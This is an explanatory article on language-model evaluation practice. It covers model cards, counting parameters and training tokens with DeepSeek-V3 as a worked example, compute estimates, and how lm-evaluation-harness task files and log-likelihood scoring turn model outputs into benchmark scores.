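# Evaluation practice for open language models: model cards, parameter and token counts, and shared test software

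## Open models, model cards and shared tests: the background

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. Companies, universities and volunteer groups put many such models online for anyone to download. Developers usually attach a model card, a document that describes how the model was made, what it is for and how it scored on standard tests. Companies compare these scores when choosing a model for a product, and researchers compare them when they want to show that a new model beats an old one. The card usually gives only the name of each test and a percentage, but the score also depends on how the questions were worded, what help the model got in answering them and which software marked the answers.

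### Models, parameters and tokens

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, call a language model "a box that takes in text and generates text". Inside the box are parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers the program uses to calculate what text should come next. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training adjusts these numbers a little at a time until the predictions fit a large body of writing. After that the numbers stay fixed, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, so a model does not learn in any lasting way from a tester's questions.

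Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, according to the card in Hugging Face's *Migrate model card from transformers-repo*. Developers also measure training text in tokens. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports 300 billion for GPT-3. Each developer chooses its own tokenizer, so the same page of text can contain more tokens for one model than for another.

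A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it can only continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions, since a list of questions is also plausible text. Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training the base model further on requests and suitable responses. This extra training can matter more than size. When Liang and colleagues tested 30 models in 2022, OpenAI's instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 had the best accuracy. Anthropic's instruction-tuned model, with 52 billion parameters, finished in the top three alongside a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion. Developers often release a base model and its instruction-tuned version under nearly the same name, so it is easy to use the wrong model's score by mistake.

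A model described as "open" may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, or fully open, meaning that its training data and code are available as well. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from an expert group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, contrasts "open-weight" with "closed-weight". GPT-2 is only open-weight. Anyone can load it with a few lines of code, under a permissive licence, but OpenAI did not release the training text (40 gigabytes of web pages that Reddit users had linked to) or disclose how long the training took.

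The weights matter most for testing, because anyone who has them can rerun the test. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that when a developer gives no outside access to a model, the only scores available are the ones the developer chose to publish.

### Benchmarks and few-shot prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for marking the answers. One of the most popular is MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. For this test Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students collect 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free sources online, among them practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary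 mathematics to professional law. Each has four options, A to D, so blind guessing earns 25%. A question from high school mathematics asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. (The answer is B.)

Hendrycks and colleagues reserved five questions per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for adjusting settings, and kept 14,079 for the test itself, with at least 100 in every subject. These add up to four fewer questions than the total they report. Untrained workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace scored 34.5%. The paper estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, using the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where exam statistics existed and an educated guess where they did not.

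The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, while the three smaller versions stayed within about a point of chance. By February 2026, Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) described MMLU as "saturated above 91%", which is higher than the old estimate for experts. The test no longer separates the best models well, but it is still useful for learning how a score is produced.

Hendrycks and colleagues began each GPT-3 prompt, the text fed to the model, with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject at hand. They then added up to five questions with their correct answers, the question to be scored, and the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities that GPT-3 assigned to A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as its choice, so the model did not have to write anything.

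Showing a model solved examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting, and "5-shot" means five examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, distinguishes zero-shot prompts, which have an instruction but no examples, from one-shot prompts, which have one example, and few-shot prompts, which have as many as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. The examples don't change the model's parameters, so the title uses "learners" loosely.

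The examples change the score. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several. The effect was larger on MMLU, where Hendrycks and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 scored about 37.7% without examples and 43.9% with them. A reader who saw those two percentages on different model cards could easily take them for the scores of a weaker and a stronger model.

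### The model card as Mitchell and colleagues proposed it

The model card is older than nearly all the models that now come with one. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), published at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019, proposed that every released machine-learning model have a one- to two-page record. Mitchell and colleagues were concerned that people kept discovering the faults of such systems only after they were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. A single overall accuracy figure can hide such errors, so Mitchell and colleagues asked for disaggregated results, meaning separate figures for each group of people and for combinations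 such as age and sex.

They proposed nine sections, which developers could adapt to their case:

| Section | What the developer should put there |
|---|---|
| Model Details | Who made the model and when; version, type, licence, contact |
| Intended Use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind; uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance |
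| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, how the developer estimated variation |
| Evaluation Data | Test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, any preprocessing |
| Training Data | The same details if possible; otherwise at least the spread over groups |
| Quantitative Analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors in combination |
| Ethical Considerations | Sensitive data, risks and harms, steps taken against them |
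| Caveats and Recommendations | Remaining concerns, groups missing from the test, advice to users |

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two example cards. One is for a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card reports test results on pictures of celebrities, broken down by age and gender. When the program marked older men as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for any other group. It also missed a larger share of real smiles among men than among women.

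The other card described a program from Jigsaw, a Google sister company, that rates how toxic a comment is. Testers swapped different identity terms into artificial sentences. The first version performed badly on sentences with "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", and the fifth version performed more evenly across the terms. Even this example card lists the training data as proprietary and describes them only in general terms.

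Both programs are classifiers: they assign each input to a class or score how likely it is to belong to one. Much of the proposal is well suited to classifiers. A smile detector can make two kinds of error, seeing a smile that is not there or missing one that is, and a tester can count both for every group and report the threshold at which the program decides. A model that writes essays and computer code has no such threshold and can go wrong in too many ways to list briefly. Mitchell and colleagues did say that the framework could document any trained model. But they noted that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer, and they thought standards were unlikely to become strict enough soon to prevent misleading results, so they wanted outside audits alongside the cards.

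### From a short record to a README file

Most readers now meet model cards on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download. *Model Cards*, a page in the site's documentation, describes the card as the README.md file in the model's folder. The company used to store cards with its software library's code, away from the models. A forum index that appears with *Tips for Debugging Model Cards*, a 2020 thread with a post by stas, lists the announcement of the move to the models' own folders under December 2020.

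GPT-2's card was among those that moved, and it differs from the 2018 design in two respects. Hugging Face staff wrote it to complete a card that OpenAI had published elsewhere, so a card is not always the developer's own account. Its test results are also a single row of ten zero-shot figures, with no breakdown by group. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* still recommends disaggregated results, but says that people mostly use the section for aggregate benchmark scores. Cards "are not a requirement when publishing models", according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*.

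Hugging Face added a block of machine-readable metadata to the top of the model card file. It has fields for the language, the licence, the training datasets and the "base model", and the website uses them for its search filters and links. The "base model" field can mislead, because it names whichever model the developer started from, and that model may already be instruction-tuned. The documentation's example is Zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model.

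The metadata can also include scores. In an older format, the entry for the model Yi-34B lists a score of 64.59 on the science test ARC with 25 examples, and gives the source as the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran. In February 2026 the company introduced a newer format, which stores each score in a small file beside the model, and the website gathers the scores into a ranking for each benchmark. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* lists only the dataset, the task and the value as required entries. The date, the source, the dataset version and any notes on the set-up are optional. Each benchmark has its own configuration file, but a score entered without notes doesn't show that the tester followed it. A "verified" badge gives some evidence of this, because Hugging Face awards it only when the test ran on the company's own computing service with a particular program.

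### Why testers share software

If every team writes its own test code, their scores are not comparable, even on a benchmark with the same name. Biderman and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, because each new team has to adapt the test to its own models and details get lost along the way. For example, the official MMLU script averages over all the questions, but a programmer might just as reasonably average the scores for the 57 subjects, which gives a subject with 100 questions the same weight as one with many more. This choice shifts the result by several percentage points, and reports often omit it. The problem spreads when teams copy scores from one another. When Meta's researchers presented their first Llama models, they took the scores for two rivals, PaLM and Chinchilla, from those models' technical reports because they could not run the models themselves.

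The remedy is an evaluation harness, a program that sends a benchmark's questions to any model in a fixed way and computes the score. The best known is lm-evaluation-harness from EleutherAI, a research group that includes several of Biderman's co-authors. Its public repository dates from 28 August 2020, according to the software index ecosyste.ms, and EleutherAI's package page, *lm eval*, reports that hundreds of papers have used the program. Users choose which benchmarks to run.

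Stanford University's HELM, described in a paper by Liang and colleagues, also prescribes the tests. Before their work, the models they studied had results on an average of 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tests, even counting results in other people's papers. The original reports on two prominent models, Google's T5 and Anthropic's model, had no datasets in common. Liang and colleagues ran all 30 models with the same 5-shot prompts and raised the coverage to 96.0%.

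Testing models under identical conditions still leaves some uncertainty about how they compare. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do badly with their prompts and well with others, and they had limited information about which models had been trained on the test questions. Moreover, most scores on model cards come from different developers, who ran the tests on different dates with different software or different versions of the same software. Readers therefore need more than two published scores to compare two models.

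## What parameter and token counts tell a reader

Besides test scores, a model card often gives the model's number of parameters and the number of tokens it was trained on. These counts help readers compare scores, because a high score is more impressive from a small model that took little computation to train than from one that took a hundred times as much. Both counts rest on definitions and arithmetic, so anyone with the model's files and technical report can check much of what the card gives. A reader can use them to work out what it takes to store, run and train the model, but not how well it will answer questions.

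DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a good example to work through. Newer models have overtaken it, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the dimensions of nearly every part. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

### Counting the parameters

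A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. The length of the list is the model's width, d. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time. Both consist mostly of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and the numbers in them are the parameters. A matrix with 7,168 rows and 2,048 columns has 7,168 × 2,048 = 14,680,064 parameters. Multiplying rows by columns for every matrix and adding the results gives the model's total.

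*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the parameter count of a standard layer as 4d² + 2 × d × d_ff. The first term counts the four d × d matrices in the attention part. The second counts the two matrices in the feed-forward part, one that expands the list from length d to d_ff and one that shrinks it back to d. When d_ff is four times d, as is common in older models, the total is 12d² per layer.

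A transformer has an embedding table outside its layers, with one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), on a family of open models from the chip company Cerebras, includes a short program that counts all of a model's parameters. For a model with GPT-2's vocabulary and sequence length, a width of 768 and 12 layers, the program returns 124.4 million, of which 39.4 million are embeddings. Some researchers leave embeddings out and would report 85 million for the same model. A transformer also needs an output matrix, which turns the last layer's result into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Small models often reuse the embedding table for this. Counting the shared table twice would give 163 million.

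DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, so its layers are less simple. In 58 of the 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward part with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. A router, itself a small matrix, scores the other 256 and passes the token to the eight with the highest scores. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 2,048, or 44.0 million parameters. Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, list the shapes of all the large matrices and arrive at DeepSeek's total. The same shapes also yield the active count:

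| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Total parameters (billions) | Active for one token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table (129,280 × 7,168) | 0.93 | one row |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.41 | 11.41 |
| Ordinary feed-forward parts, 3 layers | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Experts, 58 layers (257 in each, 9 active) | 656.46 | 22.99 |
| Routers, 58 layers | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Output matrix (7,168 × 129,280) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
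| Sum | 671.0 | 36.6 |

The experts hold 98% of the model's parameters, but each token passes through only 9 of the 257 experts in each layer. DeepSeek's figure of 37 billion active parameters fits a count that includes the output matrix but not the embedding table, where the model only looks up one row per token. Including the whole table would bring the active count to 37.6 billion, which rounds to 38.

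DeepSeek also trained an extra module that predicts the token after next. This improved the main model, but users can discard the module when they run it, so the 671 billion does not include it. The module has one more layer and a matrix that combines two lists of numbers into one. If that layer has the same shape as the 58 with experts, the module adds about 11.6 billion parameters, and a count of everything in the release's files will come to roughly 683 billion. If the files also contain second copies of the embedding table and output matrix, which the module shares with the main model, the count will exceed 684 billion.

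A parameter count also depends on what the developer chooses to include. A model that accepts images has a separate network that turns them into lists of numbers. Some developers include this network in the advertised size, while others count only the language part. A few advertise an "effective" count. Google's Gemma 3n E4B, from 2025, has about 8 billion parameters, but the 4 in its name refers to how many billion must be in fast memory at once.

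Automatic counters can also miscount the parameters of a compressed model. Compression can store each parameter approximately in four bits, and some file formats pack eight of these values into one 32-bit integer. A website that counts the integers would list an 8-billion-parameter model as having 1 billion. In every case, a reader can correct the count by calculating it from the shapes, which are in an open-weight model's configuration file.

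### Memory and computation per token

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 1,342 billion bytes. Zhang and Su give this as 1,250 gigabytes because they count a gigabyte as 1,073,741,824 bytes rather than one billion. The weights take up about 671 billion bytes at 8 bits and about 336 billion at 4 bits. Real files are a little larger because developers usually keep some sensitive parts at higher precision.

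The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs because the router selects experts separately for each token in every layer. If it selected evenly among the 256 experts, a passage of only 100 tokens would use about 96% of a layer's experts, so the computer needs to keep all of them in memory. Someone who reads "37 billion active" and sets aside 74 billion bytes, or two bytes per active parameter, won't have enough memory for the model.

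The number of active parameters determines how much computation a model does per token. Each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the model performs about 2 operations per active parameter, or 74 billion per token for DeepSeek-V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that all its parameters are active for every token. It needs 810 billion operations per token, 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, although its weights take up 40% less memory. Which model counts as bigger therefore depends on whether the reader is short of memory or computing time.

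A model also needs memory beyond what its weights take up. While it processes a text, it stores some numbers for each earlier token so that the attention parts can refer back to them. DeepSeek designed its attention to need only 576 of these numbers per token in each layer. Over 61 layers, at 2 bytes per number, this still adds up to about 9 billion bytes for a text of 128,000 tokens, and most designs need considerably more.

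Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Zhang and Su analysed a training set-up, not DeepSeek's own, in which each parameter needed 2 bytes for the weight, 4 for the gradient (the direction in which training should adjust the weight) and 8 for other records the training program keeps. At 14 bytes per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would need 9.4 trillion bytes before processing any text.

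### What a token count leaves open

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but readers have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens because nobody can recover it from the weights. Even an accurate token count leaves several questions open, the most basic being how much text a token represents.

The sentence "Evaluation is costly" has 20 characters, including spaces. A tokenizer with "Evaluation" in its vocabulary might split the sentence into the four tokens "Evaluation", " is", " cost" and "ly". Another might split "Evaluation" into "Evalu" and "ation", which makes five tokens. If these rates held for a whole training set, 10 trillion tokens would be 50 trillion characters under the first tokenizer and 40 trillion under the second. A developer using the second tokenizer would need 12.5 trillion tokens to cover the same text that takes 10 trillion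 under the first.

DeepSeek says it used its own tokenizer to count its 14.8 trillion tokens. That tokenizer differs from the one for its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, partly because it can combine punctuation and line breaks into single tokens. During training, DeepSeek randomly split some of these combined tokens, so the same page could have slightly different token counts at different times.

A tokenizer also affects how well a model seems to predict text, since a short token is easier to guess than a long one. DeepSeek therefore compared base models by bits per byte, which divides the prediction error by the length of the original text in bytes. On the Pile, a text collection, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.548 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.542, where lower is better. Developers could also report the size of their training text in bytes, as OpenAI did with GPT-2's 40 gigabytes, but most give only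 tokens.

A token count may also include repeats. Reading 5 trillion tokens three times takes as much computation as reading 15 trillion once, and developers may report 15 trillion in either case. *OCCAM* (2026), on models of biological cells, explicitly defines the number of training examples as the size of the dataset multiplied by the number of passes over it. A count that includes repeats is the right figure for estimating computation, but it overstates how much distinct data the model had to learn from. DeepSeek reports that its collection contains 14.8 trillion tokens and that it trained on the same number. That suggests a single pass, though the collection may contain several copies of favoured sources.

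The headline token count usually covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to continue text. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained the model to handle longer inputs, in two phases of 1,000 steps each. Each step processed 1,920 sequences of 32,000 tokens in one phase and 480 sequences of 128,000 tokens in the other. Multiplying tokens per step by steps, as *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) does for models trained on molecules, gives about 125 billion tokens. The 14.8 trillion total excludes these tokens and the text used for post-training, the stage that turned the base model into an instruction-tuned one.

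In post-training, DeepSeek also used a version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, as a teacher to improve DeepSeek-V3's reasoning. Text generated by a teacher counts toward the student's training tokens like any other text, but producing it may have taken much more computation than training on it. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters performs about 8 × 10²³ operations to generate a trillion tokens. A student with 8 billion parameters can then train on those tokens with about 5 × 10²² operations, a sixteenth as many (the calculation is in the next part). The student's card may therefore correctly give a modest size and token count even though the teacher performed most of the computation behind the student's abilities.

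Developers also supplement human writing with synthetic text generated by a model. A trillion tokens of rephrased encyclopaedia articles add the same amount to a token count as a trillion tokens of new material.

### Estimating the computation of training

With both figures in hand, a reader can estimate how many arithmetic operations the training took. The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and D the number of training tokens. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, derives the 6 from what happens in a single matrix. Suppose that the matrix takes in three numbers and puts out two, so that it has six weights. To process one token, the program multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. This takes 2 operations per weight, or 12.

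Training then works backwards from the error in the model's prediction. Calculating how the error depends on the matrix's inputs takes another 12 operations, and the result is used to correct the weights in earlier layers. Calculating how the error depends on each weight takes 12 more. The three steps add up to 36 operations, or 6 for each of the six weights. Multiplying 6 by the number of active weights and the number of tokens gives the formula.

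For DeepSeek-V3, 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Some papers would express this as 38,000 petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. If a model card gave only the total of 671 billion parameters, a reader would calculate 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations, about 18 times too many.

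Estimating training computation from a model's total parameters, rather than only those active for each token, can reverse a comparison. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as many, but an estimate based on its total parameters would put it above Llama.

DeepSeek's records of machine time confirm the lower estimate. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. If the chips performed 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, each averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ per second, a plausible rate for this hardware. The higher estimate would require 6.2 × 10¹⁵ per second, about three times the chip's rated peak at 8-bit precision.

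Even when N is right, the formula omits some computation, because attention compares each token with earlier ones without using any weights. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight model for computer code, puts this extra computation at 6 × S × d × L operations per token, where S is the sequence length, d the model's width and L the number of layers. In a model built from standard layers, this is S / (12d) times the computation the formula counts, so it matters little when the sequence is short relative to the model's width.

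*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) drops the term whenever d is greater than S/12, following a 2020 paper by the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues that popularized this accounting. The rule is lenient, because when d equals S/12 the comparisons take as much compute as everything else combined.

*Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) made a fuller count for three Llama 2 models. Its totals were higher than the short formula's by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 13% for the 13-billion and 20% for the 70-billion. Attention's share should shrink as models get wider, so it can't explain why the gap grows. A count that assumed standard layer shapes would include about 9 billion parameters that the 70-billion model doesn't have, because its attention matrices are smaller than standard, and this may account for much of the 20%.

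The dimensions of DeepSeek-V3's attention layers imply about 14% additional computation at the 4,000-token sequences used in pretraining. Computation rises steeply with longer texts. The two phases that extended the model's input length used less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining but 4.5% as much machine time (119,000 hours). The chips may have worked less efficiently in those phases, but longer sequences alone would increase the computation per token.

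Some of the remaining gaps come from differences in definition. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. *Cerebras-GPT* excludes this repeated work from its count. Repeating the whole forward calculation raises the total from 6 operations per parameter per token to 8. DeepSeek-V3's extra prediction module adds roughly 4% to its training computation. Operations also differ in speed. DeepSeek did most of its multiplications at 8-bit precision, which in theory makes them twice as fast. The formula is accurate enough to distinguish 3 × 10²⁴ operations from 6 × 10²⁵, but not to rank two models whose estimates are within about 20% of each other.

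The estimate also does not measure what the whole project cost. DeepSeek priced the training at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, and noted that this figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

### Tokens per parameter

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, because the formula depends only on the product of N and D. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022 a team at DeepMind tested whether this was a good ratio. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for the combination that predicted text best at each level of computation. They concluded that model size and the number of training tokens should increase in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

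To confirm it, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On most tests, it outperformed the company's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10²³ operations for training Chinchilla and 5.0 × 10²³ for Gopher, so the two took about the same amount of computation.

Developers now train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The DeepMind team had looked for the best model for a given amount of training computation, without counting the computation needed to use the model afterwards. Training Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, 1.3 × 10²³ more than Chinchilla, but it needs only 16 billion operations to process a token, where Chinchilla needs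 140 billion. If both did a job equally well, the smaller model would have made up for its extra training after processing about a trillion tokens. At 16-bit precision, it also fits into 16 billion bytes of memory instead of 140 billion, which matters to people who run models on their own machines.

The ratio of tokens to parameters is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which parameters were counted. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 22 tokens per total parameter, close to the 20 that the 2022 rule recommends, but on 400 per active parameter. DeepMind derived the rule from dense models, so neither comparison shows that DeepSeek trained for too long or not long enough. A high ratio is not a fault in any case, because training a small model on more text usually still improves it, though with diminishing returns.

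### What equal counts allow, and where they stop helping

Counts are most useful when a researcher wants to hold them constant. DeepSeek did this to test a new way of spreading work evenly across a model's experts. It trained two models, each with 228.7 billion total parameters, 20.9 billion active parameters and 578 billion training tokens, and changed only the balancing method. With the new method, the score on a set of programming problems rose from 40.2 to 46.3 and the score on school mathematics from 70.7 to 74.5, while MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.2. Size, text and computation were the same for both models, so they can't explain the differences. With only one result per setting, chance could still explain at least the smaller differences.

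Counts also make scaling studies possible. Researchers train a series of small models with known N and D, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how a larger model will perform or which settings it will need. The derivation in *CWM* was done for a study of this kind. Such a curve holds for one recipe, meaning one design, one mixture of text and one training method, so matching counts alone don't make it apply to another developer's model.

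When models come from different developers or years, a better training recipe can outweigh a very large difference in computation. DeepSeek tested its DeepSeek-V3 base model and Llama 3.1 405B with the same software and settings. DeepSeek-V3 scored 87.1 on MMLU, compared with 84.4 for Llama, and led on most other tests, although Llama had taken about 11 times as much computation to train.

Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revisited the usefulness of such figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to 机器之心's Chinese-language account, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, and that total training computation had become a much poorer guide to ability than pretraining loss, the error a model makes in predicting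 text before any later training. He added that computation may still be the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes.

Anthropic disclosed at the same time that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had each taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold used in some laws. These included models that had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders, said that people often overestimate the computation behind its models. Earlier, in March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted a correction to an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had told the article's author that the model was not in the 10²⁶ class and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

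Such mistakes are easy to make with closed models, whose developers seldom publish N or D. An outsider who guesses both at twice their real value will estimate four times the real computation. Someone who infers the computation by comparing a model's abilities with those of older models will guess too high if methods have improved since. In a discussion that backslashN (2026) started on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform*, another user pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure does not rule out that the largest models exceeded 10²⁶.

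Pretraining figures also leave out the effects of later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, 机器之心 reports, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* cautions that the testers did not run all the models in the same configuration, which weakens comparisons between the two companies more than those within one. Reinforcement learning made much of the difference, which a reader could not have seen from the models' parameter and pretraining token counts alone.

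## How a harness turns a model's output into a score

A test score is harder to check than a parameter count, which a reader can verify with arithmetic. To produce a score, a program has to turn the model's probabilities into a percentage. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval) does this in a fixed order, described in LM Evaluation Harness' *Concepts & Architecture*. The harness loads a dataset, turns each row into one or more requests and sends them to the model. Then it cleans up the responses, compares them with the correct answers and averages the results. Each step requires choices, and lm-eval keeps most of the choices for a test in one short file.

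### The task file

ARC is a benchmark of school science questions from the Allen Institute for AI, nearly all with four options. The file below runs its harder part, ARC-Challenge, in cloze format, so the prompt contains the question but not the list of options. The file is adapted from an example by Biderman and colleagues.

```yaml
task: arc_challenge_demo
dataset_path: allenai/ai2_arc
dataset_name: ARC-Challenge
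fewshot_split: train
test_split: test
num_fewshot: 25
output_type: multiple_choice
doc_to_text: "Question: {{question}}\nAnswer:"
doc_to_choice: "{{choices.text}}"
doc_to_target: "{{choices.label.index(answerKey)}}"
metric_list:
  - metric: acc
  - metric: acc_norm
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

The `task` line gives the name that users type to run the test. The first `dataset` line names the collection of questions on Hugging Face, and the second names the part of it to use. `test_split` selects the questions that count toward the score, and `fewshot_split` selects the portion that supplies solved examples. Without a `fewshot_split` line, lm-eval takes examples from the training questions if there are any, otherwise from the validation questions, and failing that, from other test questions. `num_fewshot` sets the number of examples to 25. If that line is missing, lm-eval uses none, according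 to LM Evaluation Harness' *Task Configuration Reference*.

`output_type` sets the kind of request. With `multiple_choice`, the program asks how probable each option is and the model writes nothing.

The three lines that start with `doc_to` build the prompt and the answers from one row of the dataset. Double curly brackets mark where the program inserts a field from the row, and `\n` starts a new line. For a row about photosynthesis, `doc_to_text` might produce "Question: Which gas do plants take in from the air?" with "Answer:" on the line below. `doc_to_choice` supplies the text of the options. `doc_to_target` looks up the position of the correct option, counting from zero, so an answer key of C becomes 2. Biderman and colleagues found one ARC question with five options instead of four, which this file can handle because it reads the list of options from the row.

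The file does not list settings left at their defaults. By default, the program puts one space between a prompt and its answer, puts a blank line between examples, and picks examples at random using a fixed seed. The MMLU files instead take the first examples from the set that the benchmark reserves for examples, so the seed makes no difference.

`metric_list` names two ways of choosing the model's answer from the probabilities, `acc` and `acc_norm`, and the program reports both. The last line is the task version, which contributors are supposed to raise whenever they change the file in a way that could break comparisons. Two results with different task versions may therefore come from different tests.

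Switching this test from cloze format to letter format requires changing two lines: `doc_to_text` has to list the options after the question, and `doc_to_choice` has to supply the letters A to D. For some models, the change moves the score by more than 20 points. Before version 0.4.0, lm-eval ran MMLU in a hybrid of the two formats, listing the options with their letters but scoring the text of each answer. MMLU scores from those earlier versions of lm-eval are therefore not comparable with recent ones.

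### Scoring an answer by its probability

The ARC file needs the probability of each answer given the prompt. An answer usually has several tokens, and the model predicts one at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Multiplying many small numbers soon gives a result too small for a computer to store accurately. Programs therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

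log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer. The sum is the log-likelihood of the answer. It is always zero or less, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer is.

A harness can calculate the log-probability of an answer in a single pass through the model, because a transformer predicts the next token at every position in the text at once. The harness joins the prompt and the answer and leaves off the last token, since nothing after it needs predicting. For each token in the answer, it looks up the log-probability the model gave that token at the preceding position, then adds these up.

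Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and two of the options are "Paris" and "the city of Lyon". The model assigns "Paris", a single token, a log-probability of −2.0. The four tokens of "the city of Lyon" get −1.0 for "the", −0.9 for "city", −0.1 for "of" and −2.0 for "Lyon", which add up to −4.0. "Paris" has the higher raw sum, equivalent to a probability of 13.5% against 1.8%.

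Raw sums favour short answers, because each additional token can only lower the total. Researchers have tried several corrections, and they do not always select the same answer:

| Scoring rule | Calculation | "Paris" (1 token, 5 bytes) | "the city of Lyon" (4 tokens, 16 bytes) | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | sum of log-probabilities | −2.0 | −4.0 | Paris |
| Per token | sum ÷ number of tokens | −2.0 | −1.0 | Lyon |
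| Per byte | sum ÷ number of bytes | −0.40 | −0.25 | Lyon |
| Mutual information | sum with the question − sum without it | 7.0 | 6.0 | Paris |

Dividing by length makes the model's answer wrong here. The word "of" is almost certain after "the city", so it raises the longer answer's average without making Lyon any more likely to be the capital. The correction helps in other questions, such as when the right answer is a long phrase and a wrong one is a single common word.

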